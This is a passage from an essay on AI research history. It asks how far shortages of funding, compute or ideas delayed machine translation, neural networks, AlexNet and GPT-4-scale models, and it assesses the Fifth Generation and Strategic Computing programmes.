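The lack of electronic text was less of an obstacle than it may seem. Electronic copies of the Canadian parliamentary proceedings go back only to about the mid-1970s, but the printed volumes are much older, and somebody could have typed in part of them. At 20 words per sentence, 100,000 pairs of matching English and French sentences contain four million words. One typist working at 2,000 words an hour could enter them in about a year. Even the modest American budget before 1966 would have covered this work.

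The simplest of IBM's methods starts by treating every word in a French sentence as a possible translation of every word in the matching English sentence. Over many sentences, true translations appear together more often than chance would predict. The program raises the probability of those pairs, lowers the others, and goes through the text again. With 20 words on each side, a sentence pair contains 400 possible word pairs, so 100,000 sentence pairs contain 40 million. If each word pair takes ten operations per pass and the program makes ten passes, training takes four billion operations. A computer that performed a million operations a second would finish in a little over an hour.

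Memory was a tighter constraint. Even with vocabularies of only 1,000 words in each language, the program has to store up to a million probabilities, which take about four megabytes. A large mainframe of the mid-1970s had a few megabytes of main memory, and machines of the 1960s usually had much less. A program could keep the table on tape or disk, but it would run far more slowly. Translating a newspaper would also require a much larger vocabulary. So a team could probably have built a crude demonstration in about 1978, roughly ten years before IBM did, but would have struggled to do so in 1966.

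The ALPAC cut may not have caused those ten years of delay. IBM's group had the method, the money and good computers throughout the period, but it worked on speech. Well-funded translation groups elsewhere did not find the statistical approach either. By 1989, Eurotra, the European Community's translation project, had been running for about ten years and Japanese companies had been selling their systems, but both still used hand-written rules.

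With more American groups, someone might have borrowed the method from speech recognition sooner, so a lack of money may explain some of the delay. Attributing three of the ten years to money is probably generous, and the true figure could be zero. The other seven or more years passed because people didn't try an idea that was available. The calculation about machines is limited but fairly reliable, since it uses simple counts, while the division between money and ideas is a judgement.

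### Who had left neural networks before 1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known early neural network, the perceptron. The US Navy's research office supported the project from July 1957. At a press conference a year later, Rosenblatt predicted that later machines would recognise people and call out their names. In the usual account, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT then published *Perceptrons* (1969), a book of proofs about what such machines could not do, and the field lost its funding until the 1980s.

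A single-layer network has severe limits. The standard example is that it cannot compute exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such a network multiplies the two inputs, each 0 or 1, by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold θ.

- For two zeros to give the answer 0, θ must be at least 0.
- For either input alone to give the answer 1, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ.
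- Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ, and the network wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are 1.

No choice of weights avoids this, but adding a unit between input and output does, because that unit can detect when both inputs are on and cancel the answer.

Researchers knew all this long before 1969. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) found the exclusive-or problem in a 1961 review article. Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen problems in 1962, including how to train the inner layers of a larger network. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, who described getting stuck on that training problem.

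At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had a reliable rule for training one layer of a neural network and tried repeatedly to extend it to two. By about 1965 Widrow had lost his enthusiasm and was using the rule in antennas that tune out interference. It worked very well there, and engineers later built it into modems and telephone echo cancellers. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), was running out of research money around then and felt that further improvements were getting harder. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Then it spent more than a year persuading ARPA to pay for a robot.

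Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on perceptrons about three years before the book came out. Only Rosenblatt continued, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert's criticism could still have influenced funders years before it appeared in print. They had begun their study in 1963, and Minsky had been making similar arguments in public since the late 1950s. Papert later said they were motivated partly by the funding and effort being wasted on neural networks.

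Symbolic AI certainly received far more money than neural networks. ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, nearly all of it for symbolic AI at a few universities. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that his office had around $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt never received funding on that scale.

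A Cornell colleague, Richard O'Brien, instead recalled that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that limited military research money to work of military use. The two accounts may cover different funders or projects. The final report on Cornell University's *Cognitive Systems Research Program* names the Navy as the main funder since 1959, but also lists the National Science Foundation and, for one year, the National Institutes of Health. Rosenblatt also had other projects, including experiments on memory in rats.

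More money may not have helped. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's grants at the Navy, thought a larger machine would have been pointless. Denicoff's theory was that any programme produces 80–90% of its results within a few years. Both men had some reason to defend their office's decisions, but the other two groups' experience supports their views. A bigger perceptron with the same training rule would still have had only one layer that could learn.

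Olazaran puts more weight on power. He argues that researchers did not have to give up on networks with several layers because of the proofs, and that symbolic AI won because it had the advantage of ARPA's support and the digital computer. Limited access to computers supports his case. The SRI group, for instance, had no computer for simulations until 1964. But if anyone had found a way to train several layers in 1965, it is hard to believe that all three groups would have ignored it.

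### The method that nobody had

Widrow's rule works by measuring the error and moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. With an inner layer, the difficulty is to say which direction that is, because nobody knows what an inner unit's correct output would be. Backpropagation, the method that eventually solved the problem, finds the direction with ordinary calculus. A weight w affects the output h of an inner unit, which affects the final output y, which affects the error E, so

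dE/dw = dE/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw

The program calculates these factors backwards from the output and reuses them as it goes, so one backward pass gives the right adjustment for every weight in the network.

The formula requires units whose output changes smoothly, but the units of the 1960s jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. On either side of the jump, a small change in a weight doesn't change the output, so the derivatives are zero and give no direction for adjusting the weight.

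Yuxi Liu's essay *The Backstory of Backpropagation* traces how often people came close to the method, or found it without anyone noticing:

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Control theorists | Knew the adjoint method, a close relative |
| 1962 | Frank Rosenblatt | Used the name "back-propagating" for a set of makeshift rules |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Derived the method in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish |
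| 1971 | Paul Werbos | Developed it, but did not manage to publish it until about 1982 |
| 1982 | David Rumelhart | Invented it again |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Published the paper that made it popular |

All the ingredients for training multilayer networks by gradient descent existed by the early 1960s. Widrow used gradient descent, but only on single-layer networks. Rosenblatt studied networks with several layers, and even units with smooth outputs, but as far as Liu can see he never used gradient descent.

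Liu is puzzled by this and offers guesses, of which bad luck is the most likely. Researchers also believed that real neurons either fire or do not, and copied that. They saw learning as a way to build logical functions, which have no slope to follow. They also feared that a program following the error downhill would get stuck in a small dip far above the lowest point. Cheap computers and plentiful data would have dispelled that fear.

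More money would have helped with some of these obstacles more than others. A larger field has more chances of a lucky discovery, and more computer time might have shown that the dips were mostly harmless. But grants would have done little to change how researchers pictured a neuron, and might have paid for more machines based on the wrong picture.

The argument that a lack of funding delayed neural networks is stronger for the years after 1971. Werbos had worked out backpropagation but could not get it published. If neural networks had still been an active field with its own meetings and grants, someone might well have read his work and tried the method. But it did not spread even among the few people who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s.

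### What the computers of the 1970s could have trained

A network with two layers of weights and about 100 units in each layer has roughly 20,000 weights. Backpropagation takes about six operations per weight for each example, so a million examples take 120 billion operations. The fastest computers reached a million operations a second in the mid-1960s, and at that speed the training takes about 33 hours. Networks of around this size later learned to pronounce written English and, from 1989, to read handwritten digits.

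Harder tasks had to wait for faster or cheaper computers. TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself backgammon in the early 1990s, took about 20 trillion operations to train, or about 230 days at a million operations a second. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could have done it in about a day and a half at its top speed of 160 million operations a second, but it cost millions of dollars. A group funded by a $50,000 Navy grant could not have bought one, so slow machines and lack of money were partly the same obstacle.

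Special hardware might have been a way round this. SRI's Minos II machine of 1962 stored its weights in magnetic cores. In theory, a version with 10,000 weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, could have trained TD-Gammon in two or three days, but nobody has shown that such a machine would have worked. A sceptical computer engineer points out that a neural network has to use all its weights for every answer, whereas an ordinary program repeats a few instructions and needs much less circuitry. For most jobs in the 1970s, such as controlling a factory or an aircraft, the ordinary program was better value.

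A well-resourced team could have trained small neural networks with several layers by about 1970, if it had discovered how. Such networks became common only after 1986. Slow computers explain little of that delay, although they would have kept the results modest.

Lack of money, and of the audience that money supports, accounts for about ten of the sixteen years if a better-funded field would have adopted Werbos's method within five years, and for almost none if it would have ignored Werbos anyway. The evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth, and this estimate is much less certain than the one for speech.

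### Britain's cut

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that work on general-purpose robots and language had delivered very little. One of his main reasons was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively as a problem gets bigger. Support for AI research then fell sharply at most British universities.

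Edinburgh had been developing Freddy, a robot with a hand and a camera, and Olazaran mentions similar projects at MIT and Stanford. The Americans had more money but did not produce a general-purpose robot in the following decade either. So Lighthill's report probably harmed British research more than it delayed the first general-purpose robot. The comparison is loose, because ARPA was also becoming stricter about what it paid for.

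## Could deep learning have arrived years before 2012?

By 1986, researchers had published backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. In 1989 Yann LeCun of Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using that network's successors to process cheques. Yet most computer vision researchers ignored neural networks until October 2012, when AlexNet, which used the same basic method as LeCun's 1989 network, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

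The contest used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Programs had five guesses to name the object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. AlexNet got 15% wrong and the runner-up 26%, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Like LeCun's digit readers, it was a convolutional network, which slides the same small sets of weights across the whole picture so it can find a pattern wherever it appears. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), calls AlexNet and LeCun's LeNet "strikingly similar". But AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with LeNet's 60,000 in 1998, and a network that large needed far more pictures and compute.

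### Who paid for the method, the pictures and the chips

Bell Labs paid for LeCun's work on digit recognition, but much of the money that sustained neural network research while it was unfashionable came from Canada. In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start a programme on neural computation (CIFAR, 2024). It reportedly cost about $10 million over ten years. Hinton says a CIFAR fellowship was also part of the reason he moved to Canada in 1987. NSERC, Canada's science and engineering research council, supported his research too.

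Canadian officials like to cite deep learning as a reason to fund basic research. The University of Toronto's *'It all starts with discovery research,' federal science minister says* attributes the breakthrough to public funding that Hinton received decades earlier, while working in obscurity. The government and the university have an obvious interest in that account. A Swiss laboratory was very close behind Hinton's group, or even ahead. Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group had trained large networks on graphics chips to read handwriting in 2010, and in 2011 their convolutional network, DanNet, won four image recognition contests. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, says these wins did not change the field because the datasets were smaller. Without the Toronto group, the Swiss or somebody else would probably have tried ImageNet within a year or two. The Canadian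 money may have mattered more in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it helped a few people stay in the field.

ImageNet had much more trouble finding money. Fei-Fei Li started it at Princeton in 2007, when a typical image dataset held thousands or tens of thousands of pictures, and she wanted millions. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Li has said she applied for federal grants and won none. But she found a senior ally in Kai Li, an expert in computer systems, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*.

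Li's group first planned to hire students to check pictures collected from the web. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng give the calculation that ended this plan. They had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, and wanted about three people to check every picture at two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

That is 19 years of work for one person working around the clock. The group turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the pictures. Even so, the project strained the laboratory's finances for two years. The group published ImageNet in 2009, and it attracted little interest.

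Video game players paid for most of the development of the chips. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once to draw a scene, and training a neural network is also largely simple calculations that can run at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for other work. By one estimate the company spent many billions of dollars on CUDA, mostly for scientific computing. Investors disliked it, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009 and got surprisingly good results. Hinton then told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

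Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of these cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. The team that set off the deep learning boom needed very little money of its own because others had already paid for the expensive parts. Google bought the team's company within months for $44 million.

### What LeCun could have done in 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition network to find out how much later knowledge would have improved it. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while the rebuilt version took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original test digits are lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in LeCun's paper.

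Karpathy then added later methods one after another. Changing how the network's error was measured made it slightly worse, with 87 mistakes. A better rule for adjusting the weights brought this down to 72. Shifting the training pictures by a pixel or so to create extra examples cut it to 43. The last step was mainly dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. This reduced the total to 32 mistakes, about 60% fewer than at the start.

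More data also helped. With about seven times as many training digits and the methods of 1989, the network made 54 mistakes.

| Version | Mistakes | Training time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and data of 1989 | 82 | 3 days |
| Later methods, same data | 32 | Almost 12 days |
| Methods of 1989, seven times the data | 54 | About 3 months |
| Later methods and seven times the data | 24 | Probably 2–3 months |

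Karpathy gives the first two training times. The other two follow from the number of pictures the program processes. The original run showed the network 167,693 pictures, counting repeats, while 100 passes through 50,000 digits show it five million, about 30 times as many.

The later methods alone removed 50 mistakes, and the extra data alone removed 28. Together they removed 58, less than the sum, because both reduce how much a network memorises its examples. The methods contributed more of the gain and needed about four times the compute. Using extra compute only to train the original network for longer barely improved it.

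In principle, someone with an ordinary workstation and enough time could have built a much better digit reader in 1989. Labelling another 43,000 digits at two seconds each would have taken one person about 24 hours, so lack of money is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. People had not thought of the methods, or had not tried them on this problem, and Karpathy had the advantage of knowing which ones work.

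The experiment provides less evidence about photographs. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at about 30 mistakes and concluded that further large gains would have required a bigger network and a bigger computer.

### An AlexNet ten years earlier

AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. At that top speed, the run comes to about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. ASCI Red, the world's fastest computer in 1997, did about a trillion operations a second and could have finished the same run in two and a half weeks. But it belonged to the American nuclear weapons programme, and no vision researcher could have booked it for that long.

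By 2002, a large grant might have paid for the computing needed to develop AlexNet. If an ordinary PC of that year managed a billion useful operations a second, about 600 of them, costing $600,000 at an assumed $1,000 each, could have trained the network in a month. But Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining it, and at six days a run he could have done about 60 runs. Doing 60 month-long runs in a year would have taken five times as many PCs, at a cost of $3 million.

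Linked PCs also waste much of their capacity waiting for one another. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores. If the PCs of 2002 had wasted two thirds to nine tenths of their capacity, the bill would have been roughly $9 million to $30 million.

Labelling the pictures would have cost less. Li and Deng's 600 million seconds of labelling are about 167,000 hours, which would cost $1.7 million at $10 an hour. AlexNet trained on only 1.2 million of ImageNet's 14 million pictures, and labelling those would have cost about $140,000. Google's image search had started in 2001, so plenty of photographs were available, but without Mechanical Turk somebody would have had to recruit and manage the workers.

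A well-resourced team could probably have built something like AlexNet in about 2002, for a few tens of millions of dollars at most. That puts the delay at about ten years. This estimate is rough and assumes the team would have picked the right design, including dropout, which was new in 2012. A team without those techniques might have needed more data or more attempts.

For laboratories with ordinary budgets, the delay was much shorter. Graphics cards that were easy to program arrived around 2007, and the ImageNet pictures in 2009. The last three years of delay were mostly the time it took for people to try the two together. Teams could have entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, but older methods won both. Some engineers already trusted convolutional networks. Google was using them in 2010 to blur faces and number plates in Street View photographs, according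 to CIFAR.

### GPT-4 on the chips of 2012

Epoch AI used a simulation to estimate how large a model somebody could have trained in 2012 with unlimited money and the kind of card that AlexNet used. The simulation includes the time that cards lose while exchanging data, which limits how many can usefully work together. In the simulation, the largest possible three-month run was 10^26 FLOP, on 16 million cards. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. Epoch AI concludes that the technology of 2012 was already enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022.

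The arithmetic holds up. Three months are about 7.9 million seconds, and

16 million × 1.58 × 10^12 × 7.9 million ≈ 2 × 10^26

so the cards would have to run at half their top speed. Epoch AI assumes that a card can sustain 85% of its top speed at best, and that a cluster stays above 80% of that, or 68% overall. About 12 million cards would then have been enough.

The usual estimate for GPT-4's training run is about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of Epoch AI's hypothetical run. Epoch AI says that OpenAI used about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at a cost of around $400 million. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, so even at top speed these chips could do only 5 × 10^25 operations in three months, too few for the hypothetical run.

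Epoch AI's price covers only the cards. They also need electricity, at 244 watts each by Nvidia's rating, and computers to sit in. The table assumes one $2,000 computer for every eight cards and electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run the size of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 16 million | 3.2 million |
| Cost of the cards | $4.8 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the computers around them | $4 billion | $800 million |
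| Power for the cards | 3.9 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Electricity for three months | $600 million | $120 million |

Cooling, buildings and network cables would add to this. The larger run would have needed about four times the power of one of today's gigawatt data centres, and nobody had yet built one for AI. Doing the smaller job on 20,000 A100s, at 400 watts each, would draw 8 megawatts, about a hundredth of what the old cards would have used.

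Much else was missing in 2012:

- **The architecture.** The Transformer dates from 2017. By the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, methods for the largest models improved about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. With the methods of 2012, then, 10^26 FLOP would have achieved about as much as 3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023. That is a tenth of the compute behind GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020.
- **The text.** The web already held an enormous amount of writing, but nobody had collected and cleaned enough of it. By a rule that researchers worked out in 2022, a run of this size should use nearly twenty trillion words and pieces of words.
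- **The scaling laws.** These formulas predict how much a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. OpenAI published its version for language models in 2020. Without them, nobody could have estimated what $5 billion would buy.
- **The chips themselves.** Nvidia's total revenue was about $4 billion a year, and the stock market valued the whole company at less than $10 billion. A buyer would have had to wait while chip factories made 16 million extra cards.
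- **A reason to believe that it would work.** AlexNet's two cards cost about $600. Going from there to $5 billion takes seven tenfold increases, and investors usually want to see the results of one before they pay for the next. At one step a year, they would have got there in 2019.

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts most weight on the last of these. It suggests that even recurrent networks, the older type that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked as large language models, although training them would have been much more expensive. Gwern thinks the field lacked somebody willing to risk the compute. Sutskever, who went on to co-found OpenAI, similarly argues that the ideas existed and that, once data and compute were there too, only "conviction" was missing. This explanation is an appealing one for Sutskever to give because his own conviction turned out to be right, but people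 with equal conviction about other methods failed.

By contrast, in *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at GPT-4's level became available only around 2020. They treat the delay of just two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 as evidence that technologies appear soon after they become possible, and use it to support a wider argument that the future of technology is largely fixed.

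The two dates are compatible because they are estimates of different things. Epoch AI sets cost aside and counts chips that nobody had made, so 2012 is an estimate of when it was physically possible. Barnett and colleagues count chips that Nvidia had sold, so 2020 is roughly when a rich buyer could have bought enough of them. Neither is an estimate of when anybody had good reason to try, but 2020 is a sensible choice for that too, because the scaling laws and GPT-3 both appeared that year.

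2020 is a much better estimate than 2012 on the definition used here, which is what a well-resourced team could have done had it chosen to. It could still be a few years too late. Barnett and colleagues do not show their calculation, and the result depends on how large a share of the world's chips one buyer could get. A government willing to buy most of Nvidia's output could have started sooner. So could a company that had ordered chips years ahead, but it would have had to be convinced before it placed the order.

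The two-year lag is also weak evidence about AI in general, because GPT-4 came when several rich companies were watching for this kind of opportunity. Delays could have been longer in 2002, when hardly anybody with money was looking at neural networks.

### Paying for failures

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern gives a reason why nobody spent a few tens of millions of dollars on a large neural network in 2002. With the right techniques, researchers could have built prototypes on the supercomputers of the time that were impressive enough to justify further investment. But they could find those techniques only by building many prototypes that failed, and nobody would pay for supercomputer time to produce failures. The field had to wait until computers were so cheap that researchers could fail repeatedly on almost no budget.

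The earlier formula for years gained shows how long such a wait can be. Suppose that a laboratory can just afford one training run of the necessary size, and that it takes N runs to get the method right. If the cost of a run falls at the rate g, the laboratory can afford all N runs for the same money after

ln(N) / g years

If the price of a run halves every two years, 60 runs will cost what one originally did after ln(60)/0.35, or about 12 years. A funder willing to pay for all 60 at once would not have to wait. The figure of 60 is only a guess based on Krizhevsky's year of adjustments, and finding a method from scratch may take thousands of attempts.

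Gwern adds that general methods look worst when computers are weak. With little data and compute, researchers get better results by building in knowledge by hand, as the designers of translation programs did with grammar rules. Neural networks lost early comparisons, got less funding, and then had even less to show. Their supporters predicted that neural networks would win once computers were fast enough, but they had no way to prove it, and the prediction sounded like wishful thinking. Gwern concludes that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks triumphed in the 1970s.

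The argument that deep learning had to wait for cheap computing power is convincing for the 1970s, when computers could train only small networks. AlexNet also fits it well, because two students with about $600 worth of graphics cards could afford a year of trial and error that no laboratory could have carried out on a supercomputer.

Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet before anyone had shown that neural networks could use it, and she was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time. This counts against Gwern's claim that the right techniques, once found, justified creating the necessary datasets. Somebody with the same idea and a bigger budget could have built a smaller version years earlier, which also counts against the idea that progress had to wait until failed experiments were cheap.

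Karpathy's results also pose a problem for Gwern's argument. Shifted images and dropout clearly improved even the tiny network of 1989, so researchers would not have needed a supercomputer to see their value. Each run would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the same run would have taken about nine hours by 1999, and anyone with a PC could have made dozens of attempts in a month. But so few people were running such experiments that dropout did not appear until 2012.

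Funders did pay for some failures. Japan's government paid for the Fifth Generation project, an expensive attempt in the 1980s to build computers for logical reasoning, and the European Community paid for Eurotra. Funders were willing to risk large sums on approaches that respected experts recommended. The trap that Gwern describes was real, but it depended partly on which experts the funders listened to.

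Lack of money could therefore plausibly have caused part of the ten-year delay to AlexNet. If a $30 million programme had started in 2002 and succeeded after five years of failures, the result would have come in 2007, and lack of money would account for five years of the delay. If the recipients had instead spent the money on the methods then in fashion, lack of money would account for almost none of it. The second outcome was probably more likely, because most computer vision researchers in 2002 would have thought a giant neural network a waste of a grant.

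### Hooker's hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes the delay to the kind of computer that was available. It argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are better. The main components of neural networks were in place by 1989, but most researchers did not accept them until the 2010s. Hooker calls the period when neural networks were out of favour "the lost decades".

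Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles this badly because the numbers reach it one after another through a narrow channel from memory, leaving it idle much of the time. A GPU does thousands of these multiplications at the same time. Symbolic AI programs, by contrast, follow logical rules and ran well on ordinary processors, and symbolic AI researchers also had convenient programming languages.

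Some engineers tried to build better hardware for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Hooker mentions an analogue chip from 1991 and a machine from 1998 that looked promising but did not last. Every new version required custom silicon, and there were too few customers to pay for it. Other parallel computers of the period suited logic programs better than neural networks. The company that made one of them, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after it lost its DARPA funding.

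According to Hooker, developing a modern chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. If a chip for neural networks had cost about that much in the 1990s, it would have required several times the Canadian programme's ten-year budget. A defence agency could have afforded it, so the hardware lottery was partly a matter of funding. But the agency would have had to keep paying for new versions, because ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a special chip soon lost its advantage.

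The timing supports Hooker only in part. Deep networks did take off on GPUs, but she cites work from 2004 and 2006 that already used GPUs for neural networks, and most of the field took no notice for another six years. The lack of pictures to train on explains much of that delay. Google's use of 16,000 cores also shows that ordinary processors could train large networks if someone bought enough of them. Poor hardware made neural networks perhaps a hundred times more expensive than they needed to be, but a rich enough funder could have paid the difference. And although the available hardware suited symbolic AI, decades of work on that approach did not produce good image recognition.

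Hooker thinks the same thing may be happening now to ideas that do not suit GPUs. Her example is capsule networks, which Hinton and others proposed in 2017 to help programs recognise objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that now dominate AI. They might work very well on hardware designed for them, or they might not be a very good idea. Somebody would have to pay for that hardware to find out, and Hooker admits it is hard to estimate beforehand how an idea would do on different machines.

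## What can public research programmes speed up, and what can they not?

Machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks were all short of money for a time, and all eventually worked. Looking only at cases like these tends to make money seem like the main obstacle, because it leaves out ideas that had plenty of money and failed anyway. Governments have funded some of those too. In the 1980s Japan spent about $400 million on one ten-year AI programme and the United States committed $1 billion to another. Most of the capabilities they promised arrived long after the deadline.

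Leaving out the failures also makes speeding up a capability look cheaper than it is. Suppose a funder in 1982 could choose among ten approaches to a problem, each needing $400 million, and only one would have worked. In hindsight, it would seem that $400 million could have brought the capability forward by years. But a funder who did not know which approach would work would have needed $4 billion to be sure of funding the right one.

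### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and set up an institute called ICOT to run it. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* puts logical inference from stored knowledge at the centre of future computing. A program would hold facts and rules, such as "a robin is a bird" and "all birds have feathers", and work out that robins have feathers. New computers with many processors would make such deductions very quickly.

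The plan had numerical targets for several applications, which Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) lists. Three of them are easy to compare with what happened later:

| Application | Target | When programs reached roughly that level |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100,000-word vocabulary, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation | Mid-2010s |
| Dictation | 10,000-word vocabulary | 1997, in English |
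| The board game Go | A strong amateur player | About 2009 |

The dates for translation and Go are approximate because nobody ran the project's own tests on later programs. Methods other than logical deduction succeeded in all three cases. Dictation came from statistics, translation came from neural networks, and Go programs improved when they began to judge a move by playing out thousands of partly random games.

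Informed people did not think the targets were far-fetched. Gaines, a computer scientist in Canada, called the speech targets "not very demanding" and thought much the same of the translation targets.

The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) records that it employed 90 people at ICOT and another 500 at contractors in the year to March 1992, so a shortage of staff is unlikely to have been the problem.

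ICOT did build the computers. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes five models, one with 512 processors. That was fewer than the 1,000 Japan had first announced, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), but many more than the 64 in the 1989 prototype. ICOT also wrote an operating system and a program that proved theorems. The theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in algebra.

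Hardly anybody used the results of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project. A ministry-appointed committee rated the research highly but thought it too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. In *Report on FGCS Project*, an outside evaluation from 1992, Gallaire found few real applications and no direct benefit yet to Japanese computer makers.

Ordinary computers had also caught up. ICOT's first special-purpose machine, due at the end of 1983, was meant to make 30,000 inferences a second. Ten years later, ICOT's own language ran at 3.7 million inferences a second on a standard workstation, more than 100 times as fast. ICOT then spent ¥1.3 billion a year for two years, mainly on rewriting its software to run on other people's machines.

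Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project say critics judged it by the wrong test. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that its purpose was always basic research for the world, not Japan's competitiveness. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact at close to zero but thought it was too early to judge basic research by that measure. The project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, according to a June 1992 New York Times report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

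These are fair points about the value of the research, but they do not support the idea that money brings capabilities forward. The project largely succeeded in building its machines, and they still did not make translation or dictation much easier.

### Strategic Computing

The Japanese plan alarmed Americans, and DARPA used it to win money from Congress. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American public support for computing, gives the budget as $1 billion over ten years. The programme was to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the army, and a system to help the navy manage battles.

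All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The best-known expert system, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years to write, according to Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a 2002 history by Roland and Shiman. Strategic Computing aimed for systems with 30,000 rules. At MYCIN's pace, writing that many would have taken more than 1,200 person-years, so DARPA paid two companies to develop tools for writing rules faster.

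DARPA also expected faster computers to help. Computers did get faster, but the expert systems did not scale up. With more rules, the number of combinations a program had to consider exploded, and nobody found a good way to connect the rules to what a camera or microphone picked up. After four years DARPA was about to end the contracts with both companies.

The self-driving vehicle had similar trouble. On its test road in Colorado it could usually distinguish tarmac from dirt, but not when trucks had carried dirt onto the tarmac. Shadows also caused errors, as did the low autumn sun shining off pebbles in the road surface. The contractor had to pass public demonstrations on fixed dates, so it concentrated on whatever each demonstration required. The vehicle's method for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, and the contractor could not even test it in a car park.

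DARPA had promised useful self-driving vehicles by the early 1990s. About 25 years after that deadline, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was carrying passengers in Arizona in cars that use neural networks to recognise their surroundings.

The extra money could probably have removed only a little of that delay, judging by the earlier formula for a whole field. In 1988 the programme raised federal spending on AI research from $159 million to $274 million, about 1.7-fold. If research effort was otherwise growing 40% a year, as in the estimate for speech recognition, a lasting increase of that size would bring capabilities forward by ln(1.7)/ln(1.4), or about 1.6 years. Even that gain would require researchers to have spent the money on methods that would eventually work.

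Other parts of the programme did well. It helped show that computers with thousands of processors were practical, and one of its planning systems, DART, organised transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. Reis had good reason to overstate the benefit, but transport planning suited a program that follows rules because planners already had the facts in a form a computer could read. For driving, the computer had to get them from a camera.

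### A product that waited for faster computers

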